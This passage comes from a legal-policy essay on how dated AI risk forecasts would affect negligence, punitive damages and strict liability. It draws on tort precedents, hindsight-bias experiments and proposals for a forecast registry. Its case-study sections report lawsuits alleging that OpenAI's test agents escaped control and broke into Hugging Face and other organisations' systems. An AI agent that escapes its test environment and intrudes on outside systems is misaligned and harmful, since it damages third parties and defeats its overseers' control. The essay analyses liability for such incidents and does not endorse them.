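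The fire in Sydney Harbour led to a second case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), which limits the rule in *Bolton*. The owners of two ships damaged in the fire sued the same defendant, and this time the Privy Council found it liable. On the evidence in the new case, a competent ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in exceptional circumstances. The court explained that a reasonable person needs a valid reason to ignore even a tiny risk, such as the cost of removing it. The cricket club had a valid reason because it would have had to build a much higher fence or stop playing. The *Wagon Mound*'s crew had no such reason, since they could have prevented the leak by closing a valve, and letting the oil escape was illegal and wasted the oil.

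The same court treated the same fire as unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966. The rulings differed because the evidence did, and the claimants' interests had affected the evidence. In the first case, the wharf's owner could hardly argue that the oil was an obvious fire hazard, because its own welders had kept working above it, and at the time a claimant in New South Wales who was partly to blame recovered nothing. The shipowners who sued in the second case didn't have this problem. A dated note about the danger of fire, written by the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil, would have been available in both cases.

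AI developers will often have a valid reason for accepting some risk. For example, testing a model's hacking skills helps people prepare for attacks by others. But a court would look at each precaution separately. If a developer could have run the same test with the internet physically disconnected, at little cost, it would have been required to do so even if the chance of the model escaping was small.

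### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this trade-off as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who should have been on board was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

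B < P × L.

Suppose an AI failure would cause a loss of $1 billion, and a safeguard costing $2 million would remove the risk. Whether omitting the safeguard is negligent then depends on the probability of the failure.

| Recorded probability | Expected loss, P × L | Is the $2 million safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 million | Yes, so leaving it out is a breach |
| 0.2% | $2 million | Break-even point |
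| 0.05% | $500,000 | No |

The outcome here depends on whether the recorded probability is 0.5% or 0.05%, and forecasters often disagree by more than that factor of ten. If a developer filed the same range as Anthropic's August estimate for novel weapons, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, the expected loss would be anywhere from $50,000 to $20 million, and each side could cite the end of the range that helped its case.

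The example is also unusually simple because the safeguard removes the whole risk. If it removed only 30% of a 0.5% risk, it would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out would not be a breach. A court would need estimates of the risk with and without the safeguard, for the same model and over the same period as the cost. A developer that files a single forecast for the safeguards it uses provides only one of these estimates.

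The probability must also be for the loss it is multiplied by. The invented entry gives a 6% probability of a break-in by an AI agent. Multiplying that by $1 billion gives $60 million, but this is the expected loss only if every break-in would cost $1 billion. If one in a hundred did and the rest cost little, the expected loss would be about $600,000, and the $2 million safeguard would not be worth buying. A court also should not simply use the damage that happened as the measure of loss. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders at Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets, according to the company, and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A reasonable developer would also have considered the chance of its agents breaking into a hospital's systems instead.

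For the largest disasters, applying the formula requires more precise probability estimates than anyone has. If an attack would kill a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, and the $2 million safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above one in five million. The safeguard would therefore be compulsory at a risk of one in a million but not at one in ten million, and nobody can use test results to tell those two risks apart.

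American judges rarely give juries the formula and usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is better understood as a description of how the three factors in the Restatement weigh against one another. A jury that learned of a recorded 0.5% probability and a $2 million safeguard could make the comparison itself, but would not be required to.

### A forecast is evidence, not the test

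The examples so far treat the developer's figure as correct. A court would not have to accept it, because the standard in negligence law is objective and depends on what a reasonable person would have expected. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him over several weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he should not be liable if he had honestly used his best judgement, however poor. The English court refused to make liability depend on each person's judgement and held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence.

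A developer that sincerely files 0.05% is in the same position as the farmer if a competent team with the same test results would have arrived at 0.5%. In the example, the court would use 0.5% and find a breach. The filing would still help the defence somewhat if the developer had kept a record of how it reached the figure. The developer could then show that it had counted past incidents, consulted outsiders and considered the obvious ways to fail, and a court might decide that the mistake was reasonable.

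Similar figures from other companies would help a developer's defence but would not be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owner responsible because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every frontier developer put the chance of a break-in at 0.1%, a court could still find that they had all underestimated it.

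A high figure, by contrast, shows what the developer actually knew, though it doesn't prove a breach. A company that files a forecast of 5%, takes every precaution worth its cost and still has an accident has not been careless, unless the remaining risk was so great that it should not have run the system. But if the company files the same forecast and leaves out a cheap safeguard, the claimant no longer has to argue about what a reasonable developer would have believed.

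Such a filing could also support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. In California a claimant can get them by proving malice, which includes "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than for ordinary negligence. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved. A forecast approved by the chief executive would therefore put the company at much greater risk of punitive damages than the same figure in a junior researcher's notes.

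### Experiments on hindsight

Jurors are supposed to judge a decision on what the defendant could have known at the time, but they find this difficult. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. The average probability given to a British victory was about 34% among people who didn't know the result and about 57% among people who were told that the British had won. Telling people that the Gurkhas had won also raised the average for a Gurkha victory. The effect persisted in a further experiment, in which Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome.

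People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. When asked afterwards to recall their answers, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This is a good argument for writing forecasts down, because a developer's staff might otherwise honestly testify to a belief they never held.

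*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the experiment that comes closest to a negligence trial. One group of participants acted as officials at a hearing and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Both groups received the same evidence about the risk. Of the officials, 24% thought the precaution necessary, while 57% of the jurors found the city negligent for leaving it out.

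These were volunteers reading summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. But hindsight bias also affects professional judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described a lawsuit to American federal magistrate judges and told different judges different outcomes of the appeal. When asked which outcome had been most likely, the judges tended to choose the one they had been told.

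### Would a dated forecast correct the bias?

Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn a third group about hindsight and ask its members to imagine other ways events could have turned out, but this made no significant difference to their verdicts. Other remedies have worked better. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) found that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis if they first wrote down a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington (1998) found that mock jurors were less affected if the defence lawyer's closing speech warned them against second-guessing the defendant.

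None of these experiments gave jurors a forecast that the defendant had filed before the accident. Such a forecast might help a little, because a definite figure may influence jurors' own estimates, as numbers often do, and is harder to forget than a general instruction to be fair. But Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors had the same evidence about the flood risk as the officials and still reached a different conclusion. A juror could also easily take a forecast of 0.1% as proof that the company had been complacent.

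That reaction is partly rational. Suppose a juror begins by thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 0.1%, as the developer filed, or 10%. An accident is a hundred times more likely if the risk was 10%, so after hearing about the accident, the juror should be about 99% sure that the developer's figure was too low. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the developer should have known. Negligence depends on what a careful team could have worked out beforehand, and the accident provides little evidence of that.

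A defendant's forecast can correct false memories of what it believed, but it can't show what a reasonable developer would have believed, which is the judgement that hindsight distorts. Forecasts of the same failure that several other developers filed in the same month would be better evidence of that, although the court in *The T.J. Hooper* warned that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. A forecast by the victim's own expert would also be better evidence, but victims don't hire experts before an accident.

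Courts also have older ways of dealing with hindsight bias. American rules of evidence, for example, generally prevent a claimant from using improvements the defendant made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. Rachlinski has argued that several such rules make sense as responses to the bias, because they replace a judgement made after the event with something fixed earlier, such as the customs of a profession. A forecast registry would serve the same purpose if courts trusted it.

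### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the best available test of what a recorded forecast might have added, although it is not a negligence case. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states in demanding explanations from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation, subpoenaed the company for information at the end of September, and sued on 16 November.

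The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its business, OpenAI Group PBC. It claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended it to. The complaint also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares.

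Rob Bonta, the attorney general, would have to prove foreseeability as a separate element of a negligence claim, but he does not have to for the first claim. He still raises it at the start to counter what the complaint calls "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them with poor supervision in an environment with weaknesses they could exploit.

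The complaint gives several reasons for thinking that OpenAI knew. The company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade". It fitted safeguards to the models it released but deliberately left them out or removed them in experiments. In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta adds that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, and that since July the company and others have identified similar attacks by its agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information.

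He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to the complaint, the company assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant supervision. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

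California is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a judge rather than a jury decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so a judge's hindsight would matter more than a jury's.

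OpenAI has defended what it did after the attack more fully than what it did before. In a statement that Smalley quotes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the company lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misalignment. Xinhua reports that the company also said the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its services. The company's remark that every major laboratory had identified the same problem might persuade a judge that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* it would not show that any of them had been careful enough.

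### What a forecast would have added for each side

A forecast filed before the test would have helped California most in showing deception. Suppose OpenAI had told the public that its tests took place in secure conditions, while a sealed entry gave a 30% chance that agents would break into an outside system within six months. Bonta could compare the two statements directly. Without such an entry, he has to infer what the company believed from its general warnings and from what its staff saw.

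Those warnings are weaker evidence than they look. The complaint's introduction doesn't distinguish attacks by people using AI from attacks by OpenAI's own agents during a test, and a company could worry about the first for ten years without expecting the second. The warnings show that OpenAI knew AI could be used to attack computers, but not how likely it thought an escape from this particular test was, which a forecast would have shown.

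The record could also have shown how OpenAI's view changed. If the company had been required to update its entry, it would have had to decide whether the alerts of 27 June and 5 July changed the probability. Raising the estimate from 1% to 20% and then deciding to carry on would be strong evidence for the state. If the estimate had stayed at 1%, whoever had reviewed the alerts would have to explain why.

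The state could also use a high forecast to support its nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a finding that paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. Proof that the companies actually knew of the danger was central to the case. OpenAI's situation is different because it was running experiments rather than advertising a product, but a court looking for proof of knowledge would find it in a recorded forecast of 30%.

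OpenAI could have benefited too, particularly if its forecast had been public. Critics would have found it hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding the danger if it had published a 6% chance of exactly that event and listed the safeguards it planned to leave out of the test. They could have objected in advance, and Hugging Face could have taken precautions. A public forecast of 0.1% would have been a weaker defence, given the earlier losses of control, but it might still have supported the argument that OpenAI did not knowingly take a serious risk with other people's systems.

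Claimants are already citing probabilities. In November 2026 four organisations, among them the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, and it cites Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly. That figure is too vague to be good evidence about any particular decision by Anthropic, and Amodei did not connect it to any safeguard the company could have bought. A narrow forecast would be much more useful to a court, and a company's lawyers might prefer a vague one for that reason.

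### Florida's negligence claim

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to people who use ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint runs to more than 80 pages and has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally. The state wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times what California is asking for.

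Foreseeability is a legal requirement of the negligence count. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court separated two questions about it. For duty, a court asks whether the defendant's conduct created a "foreseeable zone of risk" that posed a general threat of harm to others. For proximate cause, it asks more specifically whether the injury that happened was a likely enough result of that conduct. A broad forecast might be enough for duty, but a claimant would need something closer to the actual injury for proximate cause.

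Forecasts would also be easier to make for Florida's case than for California's. People have a vast number of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's researchers have predicted how often a new model will misbehave in them and checked the predictions after release. If the company expects dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10 million, it should expect about 100 cases in a billion conversations. It could not foresee which users would get the advice, but it could hardly call the hundredth case a surprise. The dispute would be about whether a better filter was worth its cost and whether the advice caused the user's injury.

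The scale also affects how a small probability sounds to a jury. A lawyer could truthfully say either that the risk was one in 10 million or that OpenAI expected a hundred people to get dangerous advice. A registry could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to report both the rate and the expected number of cases.

### Strict liability

Florida's complaint includes a negligence claim and a strict liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the state's Supreme Court kept a test under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. It declined to adopt a newer test that would have required claimants to show that a better design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. If the courts treat ChatGPT as a product, which is disputed, OpenAI's own estimate of the danger would matter much less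 under the consumer expectations test than under negligence.

Foreseeability also plays a part in strict liability, which courts have long applied to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Third Restatement limits this category to uncommon activities that create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A forecast that assumes good safeguards would be direct evidence of whether such a risk exists. If a developer filed a 6% chance of serious physical harm with every reasonable precaution in place, the filing would support an argument that its work is abnormally dangerous.

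*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a more direct route before Congress. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that means liability without proof of fault, the owner of a system that an AI agent had broken into would need to prove what the agent did and what damage it caused. A recorded probability, whether 0.1% or 30%, would not determine whether the developer had to pay, though it could still affect punitive damages if the law allowed them.

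Strict liability would also leave the developer, rather than the court, to apply the Hand formula. A company that must pay for a $1 billion accident whether or not it was negligent has a financial reason to buy the $2 million safeguard whenever it believes the risk is above 0.2%. It needs an honest forecast for its own use, and no judge has to reconstruct what it should have believed. This works only if the company can pay for the full loss. If it is worth $500 million, a $1 billion loss costs it no more than a $500 million loss, so it will buy the safeguard only if it thinks the risk is above 0.4%.

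The legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts left to order payment. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, which the developer can afford, to reflect the larger disaster its conduct risked. Suppose that each year a system has a 5% chance of causing an accident that a court can compensate and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost on average, a court would add $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million, to the damages each time the smaller accident happened.

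A recorded forecast would then matter a great deal again, because a court would need the probability of the catastrophe to set the amount. That probability is also the number developers are least able to estimate. If an estimate of one in a million could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the correct addition could be anywhere from $2 million to $200 million.

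## Why writing a risk down can increase liability

Suppose two developers test AI agents with internet access, and both sets of agents break into someone else's systems. One developer had recorded a 5% chance of this and gone ahead, while the other had never made an estimate. The second was at least as careless, but only the first has a document that the claimant can use to prove it knew of the danger. Negligence law should treat the two alike, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have expected. But punitive damages depend on what the company actually knew, and jurors may be angrier with a company that saw the danger and carried on. If so, a cautious lawyer will advise a developer not to estimate the risk at all.

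Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from car makers.

### The Ford Pinto

Ford was sued over the Pinto, and it did make a cost calculation. But the calculation was not about whether compensating the victims of burning Pintos would be cheaper than spending $11 per car on a safer fuel system, as the popular version of the story claims.

In May 1972, a car hit a six-month-old Ford Pinto that had stalled on a California freeway. The impact, at about 30 miles per hour, burst the Pinto's fuel tank. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

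The court relied mainly on Ford's own crash tests, in which the Pinto's tank leaked after impacts at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Grimshaw's. The test results had reached the executives who approved production. In April 1971, managers discussed an engineers' report that recommended delaying a protective layer for fuel tanks until 1976, which would save $10.9 million. The court found substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability of injury.

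The famous calculation is in a different document, which Ford staff wrote in 1973 for federal regulators considering a new safety rule. It dealt with fires after rollovers and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. The change would have cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million in total. It would have prevented 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued these benefits at $49.5 million, counting each death as $200,000.

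In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that the memo did not weigh the cost of lawsuits against the cost of a repair, and that the $200,000 figure came from the regulators. He also corrected the death toll, which a 1977 magazine article had put at 500 or more. The regulators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires. Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road in 1975 and 1976 and had 1.9% of the fatal accidents involving fire, although their record in rear-end fires was worse than average.

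Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford, which knew the tank was weak and put off cheap improvements. But it changes what the case shows about written risk assessments. Ford's crash tests hurt it more than any calculation of the value of life, and a company that had never run the tests would have been harder to punish.

Ford also objected to the phrase "conscious disregard of its possible results", which the jury had heard, because it could be used to condemn almost any design decision. The appeal court agreed that the rule should refer to the *probability* of injury, though it found that the wording had made no difference in this case. A developer that had recorded a forecast of 0.1% could therefore argue that it had disregarded only a possibility, but this would be much harder to argue with a forecast of 30%.

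A jury punished General Motors more directly for a calculation. A GM engineer's 1973 memo had estimated that preventing all deaths in fuel fires would be worth only about $2.20 per new car. In a 1999 trial, lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu compared this with the $8.59 it would have cost to move the fuel tank. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi (2015) calculates in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that with a realistic value for each life, the benefit would have been $77 per car, so a sound analysis would have favored moving the tank. Because the jury was punishing a flawed analysis, its verdict can't show how jurors would treat a sound one.

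### Experiments with mock jurors

Viscusi had tested that question earlier. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), 489 people eligible for jury service each read one version of a case about deaths caused by a car's electrical system. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $4 million per life, and had decided not to. Courts had already awarded the victims' families compensation. The participants said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi (2002) reports a sequel that tested two more versions on 206 people.

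| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company said it had never used | 89% | $3 million |
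| Sequel: an analysis, plus evidence that similar ones had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

By the regulator's standard, the company in the third row was right to leave out the safety feature, because the feature cost $4 million per life saved and the regulator valued a life at $3 million. Yet the median award against the company was ten times that against a company that had not looked into the risk. Viscusi suggests that the jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention.

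In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist MacCoun accepts the finding but disputes what it means. He argues that such experiments can show that an effect exists but not how large it would be in a real trial. He also doubts that hindsight bias explains the result, because everyone in the experiment knew about the deaths and only the company's reasoning differed. The participants may instead have thought it wrong to trade lives for money. If MacCoun is right, a law that hides risk analyses from juries would override a moral judgement rather than correct a mistake.

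The experiments fit AI forecasts only loosely. A forecast gives a probability but puts no price on a life, so it would lack the figure that seems to have angered the participants most. A claimant's lawyer could still compare the probability with the cost of a safeguard that the developer left out. The last row of the table suggests that a developer might do no worse than one with no forecasts if it could show that other forecasts had led it to add safeguards. A registry would preserve that evidence.

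Liability may also depend on whether a judge or a jury decides the case. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors did. MacCoun doubts that judges have much of an advantage, because jurors decide as a group and groups tend to show less hindsight bias than individuals.

### Did companies stop looking?

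Viscusi believes that verdicts like these led car makers to stop analysing risks. In 2014 GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, which by its own count had caused 13 deaths. The 315-page report it commissioned mentions no safety study of the switch, and GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi calls fear of litigation a reasonable hypothesis for the apparent lack of analysis, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether it was the cause. The lack of analysis did little to protect GM, which paid the maximum regulatory fine of $35 million, set up a compensation fund that had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015, and later agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case.

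*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues, by contrast, that thorough safety documentation reduces liability for responsible AI developers. It cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of governance could help a company in court and make insurance easier to obtain. It also cites a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

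This conflicts with Viscusi's results less than it seems to. Kierans and colleagues mainly mean records that show a company finding problems and dealing with them, while Viscusi's fictional company found a problem and did nothing about it. A forecast could become either kind of record, depending on what the developer does next. But the developer has to decide whether to file the forecast before it knows which kind it will be. Kierans and colleagues also have no evidence from trials that the helpful records outweigh the harmful ones.

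### When the law rewards ignorance

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell analysed the choice between learning about a risk and staying ignorant of it. An invented example shows how the legal rule affects this choice.

A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new agents have a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, there is a 5% chance that it causes a $1 billion accident. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $15 million safeguard would make it harmless. Without the test, the chance of an accident is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, so the expected loss is $10 million and the safeguard isn't worth buying. With the test, the developer buys the safeguard only if it finds the flaw, so the expected cost is $1 million + 0.2 × $15 million = $4 million. The test therefore lowers the expected cost to society by $6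 million.

| Legal rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million |
| Negligence, judged only by what the developer knew | $0 | $4 million |
| Negligence, including a duty to run worthwhile tests | $10 million | $4 million |

Under the rule in the second row, the developer does not run the test. It pays nothing for an accident because it took reasonable care given what it knew. Running the test would only have obliged it to buy a safeguard. Strict liability makes testing worthwhile as long as the developer can pay for the accident. A duty to test also does so, but only if a court can tell that a careful developer would have run the test, and roughly what the test would have found.

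American negligence law resembles the third row in principle, since courts can find a company careless for not investigating. But punitive damages for conscious disregard follow the second row, because a company can't consciously disregard a risk it doesn't know about. Shavell's analysis also covers learning about risks but not recording them. If a developer ran the test, discussed the result aloud and wrote nothing down, it would have the information and could still deny having had it.

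Someone who develops cancer twenty years after exposure to a chemical has to prove that the chemical can cause that cancer. If nobody has studied the question, the claim usually fails, even under a strict liability rule, as the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). The manufacturer is best placed to run the study, but a finding of harm would give claimants the proof they need. Wagner proposed that a manufacturer that had skipped basic safety testing should have to show that its product did not cause the harm.

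Her argument depends on harm that is hard to trace and on evidence that only the manufacturer is likely to produce. Break-ins by AI agents don't fit it well, because computer logs often show what the agents did, and the owner of the attacked system has logs too. An attack with a biological weapon fits much better. Investigators might find the attacker's conversations with a model and still not know whether its answers made any difference, unless someone had measured how much the model helps people with such work. Outsiders can measure this for a model the public can use, but not for one a company keeps to itself.

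### Privileges and safe harbours

Lawmakers and judges have faced this problem before and have protected several kinds of candid record. Four of these protections could serve as models for AI forecasts.

**Privilege for internal reviews.** In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court refused to let a claimant see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' care, because doctors would not criticise one another frankly if the minutes could be used in a lawsuit. In 2005, Congress similarly protected safety reports that hospitals send to approved outside bodies, though not the underlying medical records. Courts have mostly been reluctant to give other businesses similar protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeal court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have good reasons to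 carry them out anyway.

A company can abuse a privilege by using it to shield ordinary documents. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reports that before Ford launched the Bronco II, a vehicle prone to rolling over, its legal department took the unprecedented step of collecting documents about how the vehicle handled. A full privilege would also defeat the purpose of forecasts, since nobody could check one that stayed secret after an accident. A narrower privilege could sensibly cover the staff's arguments and early estimates, so that they can disagree freely before the company files its forecast.

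Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, but they can use those improvements for other purposes, such as showing that an improvement was feasible if the defendant denies it. If OpenAI disconnected its test systems from the internet after an accident, a claimant could not use that change to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. The rule would not cover a forecast made before the accident. It might not cover a revised forecast either, because many courts treat a later investigation or report as different from a repair. If a developer raised its forecast from 1% to 20% after a break-in, a claimant might therefore be able to use the new figure as evidence.

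The rule also protects companies that may not need it. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version to strict liability claims over defective products. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk more lawsuits just to keep the repair from being used as evidence in one. An AI developer with millions of users has the same reason to repair its systems, but no comparable reason to publish a probability of harm.

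**Confidential reporting in aviation.** Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. Pilots can exploit this by filing a report after any slip that might get them into trouble. The FAA tolerates this because it wants the reports, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often mistakes happen.

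A similar scheme would suit an engineer who notices that a classifier is off. But it can't hold a developer to a forecast, because the scheme depends on removing the company's name.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects American companies from investor lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, such as forecasts of next year's profits. A company qualifies if it labels the prediction as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if the investor can't prove that the company knew the prediction was false. Some courts have held that good enough warnings protect even a prediction the company didn't believe, and companies have an incentive to attach boilerplate warnings to every prediction.

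The law seems to have achieved its aim. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied technology and drug companies and found that they issued more forecasts after it passed. They did not find that the forecasts had become less accurate. But the law is an awkward model for AI. Investors can read a company's warnings and decide not to buy its shares, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. The law also protects companies whose forecasts were too optimistic. An AI developer needs protection when it correctly forecasts a high risk, and should get none when it knowingly understates the risk.

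Viscusi's own proposal comes closer to what a registry needs. Under it, a car maker that analysed a safety feature by the government's methods and found that it costs more than it is worth could show the jury the analysis, but the claimant could not introduce it separately. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would not be protected.

### Three designs for filing AI forecasts

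The simplest registry would be voluntary, give no legal protection, and need no new law. Anthropic's Risk Reports show that at least one company will publish verbal ratings on these terms. But a developer that expects to report high risk figures has good reason to stay out, while one that expects low figures risks little by filing. Investigators would therefore be least likely to get the records they most want to see. The pressure to file could grow if the practice spread. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care even though no regulator enforces it. If most frontier developers filed forecasts, a court might consider one that didn't careless.

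Compulsory filing prevents developers from staying silent. It also lets the regulator set the list of failures, so a developer can't leave one out because it looks bad. But if claimants can use every figure without restriction, the company's lawyers will want to control each entry. They can't stop the filing, so they will try to influence the number, and the developer may stop running any test that could force it to file a higher one. Penalties for late or missing entries don't prevent a developer from filing uninformative entries on time.

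A third design adds limited protection and a penalty for omissions. A victim could still use the forecast to prove negligence and recover full compensation, but a court could not treat a good-faith entry as grounds for punitive damages. The developer would lose this protection if it left out a safeguard that was worth buying at its own risk estimate, or if its internal documents contained a higher estimate that it couldn't explain. The $2 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss, for example, is worth buying only if the risk is above 0.2%. A developer that left it out would keep the protection if it had filed a risk of 0.1%, but not if it had filed 0.5%. The rule would therefore help a company like the one in Viscusi's experiment, which looked at a risk honestly and made a defensible choice.

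In this example, a developer that believes the risk is 0.5% could gain the protection by filing 0.1%, so a court would need to be able to compare the entry with the developer's internal estimates. If the developer had made no such estimates, the court could ask for the test results behind the entry.

If a developer doesn't list an obvious failure and that failure then happens, the penalty is that the court presumes the developer should have foreseen it, and the developer has to prove otherwise. The European Commission proposed a related rule in a 2022 draft directive on AI liability, which it abandoned in 2025. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, a court would have presumed that a company had breached its duty of care if the company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, though the company could rebut this.

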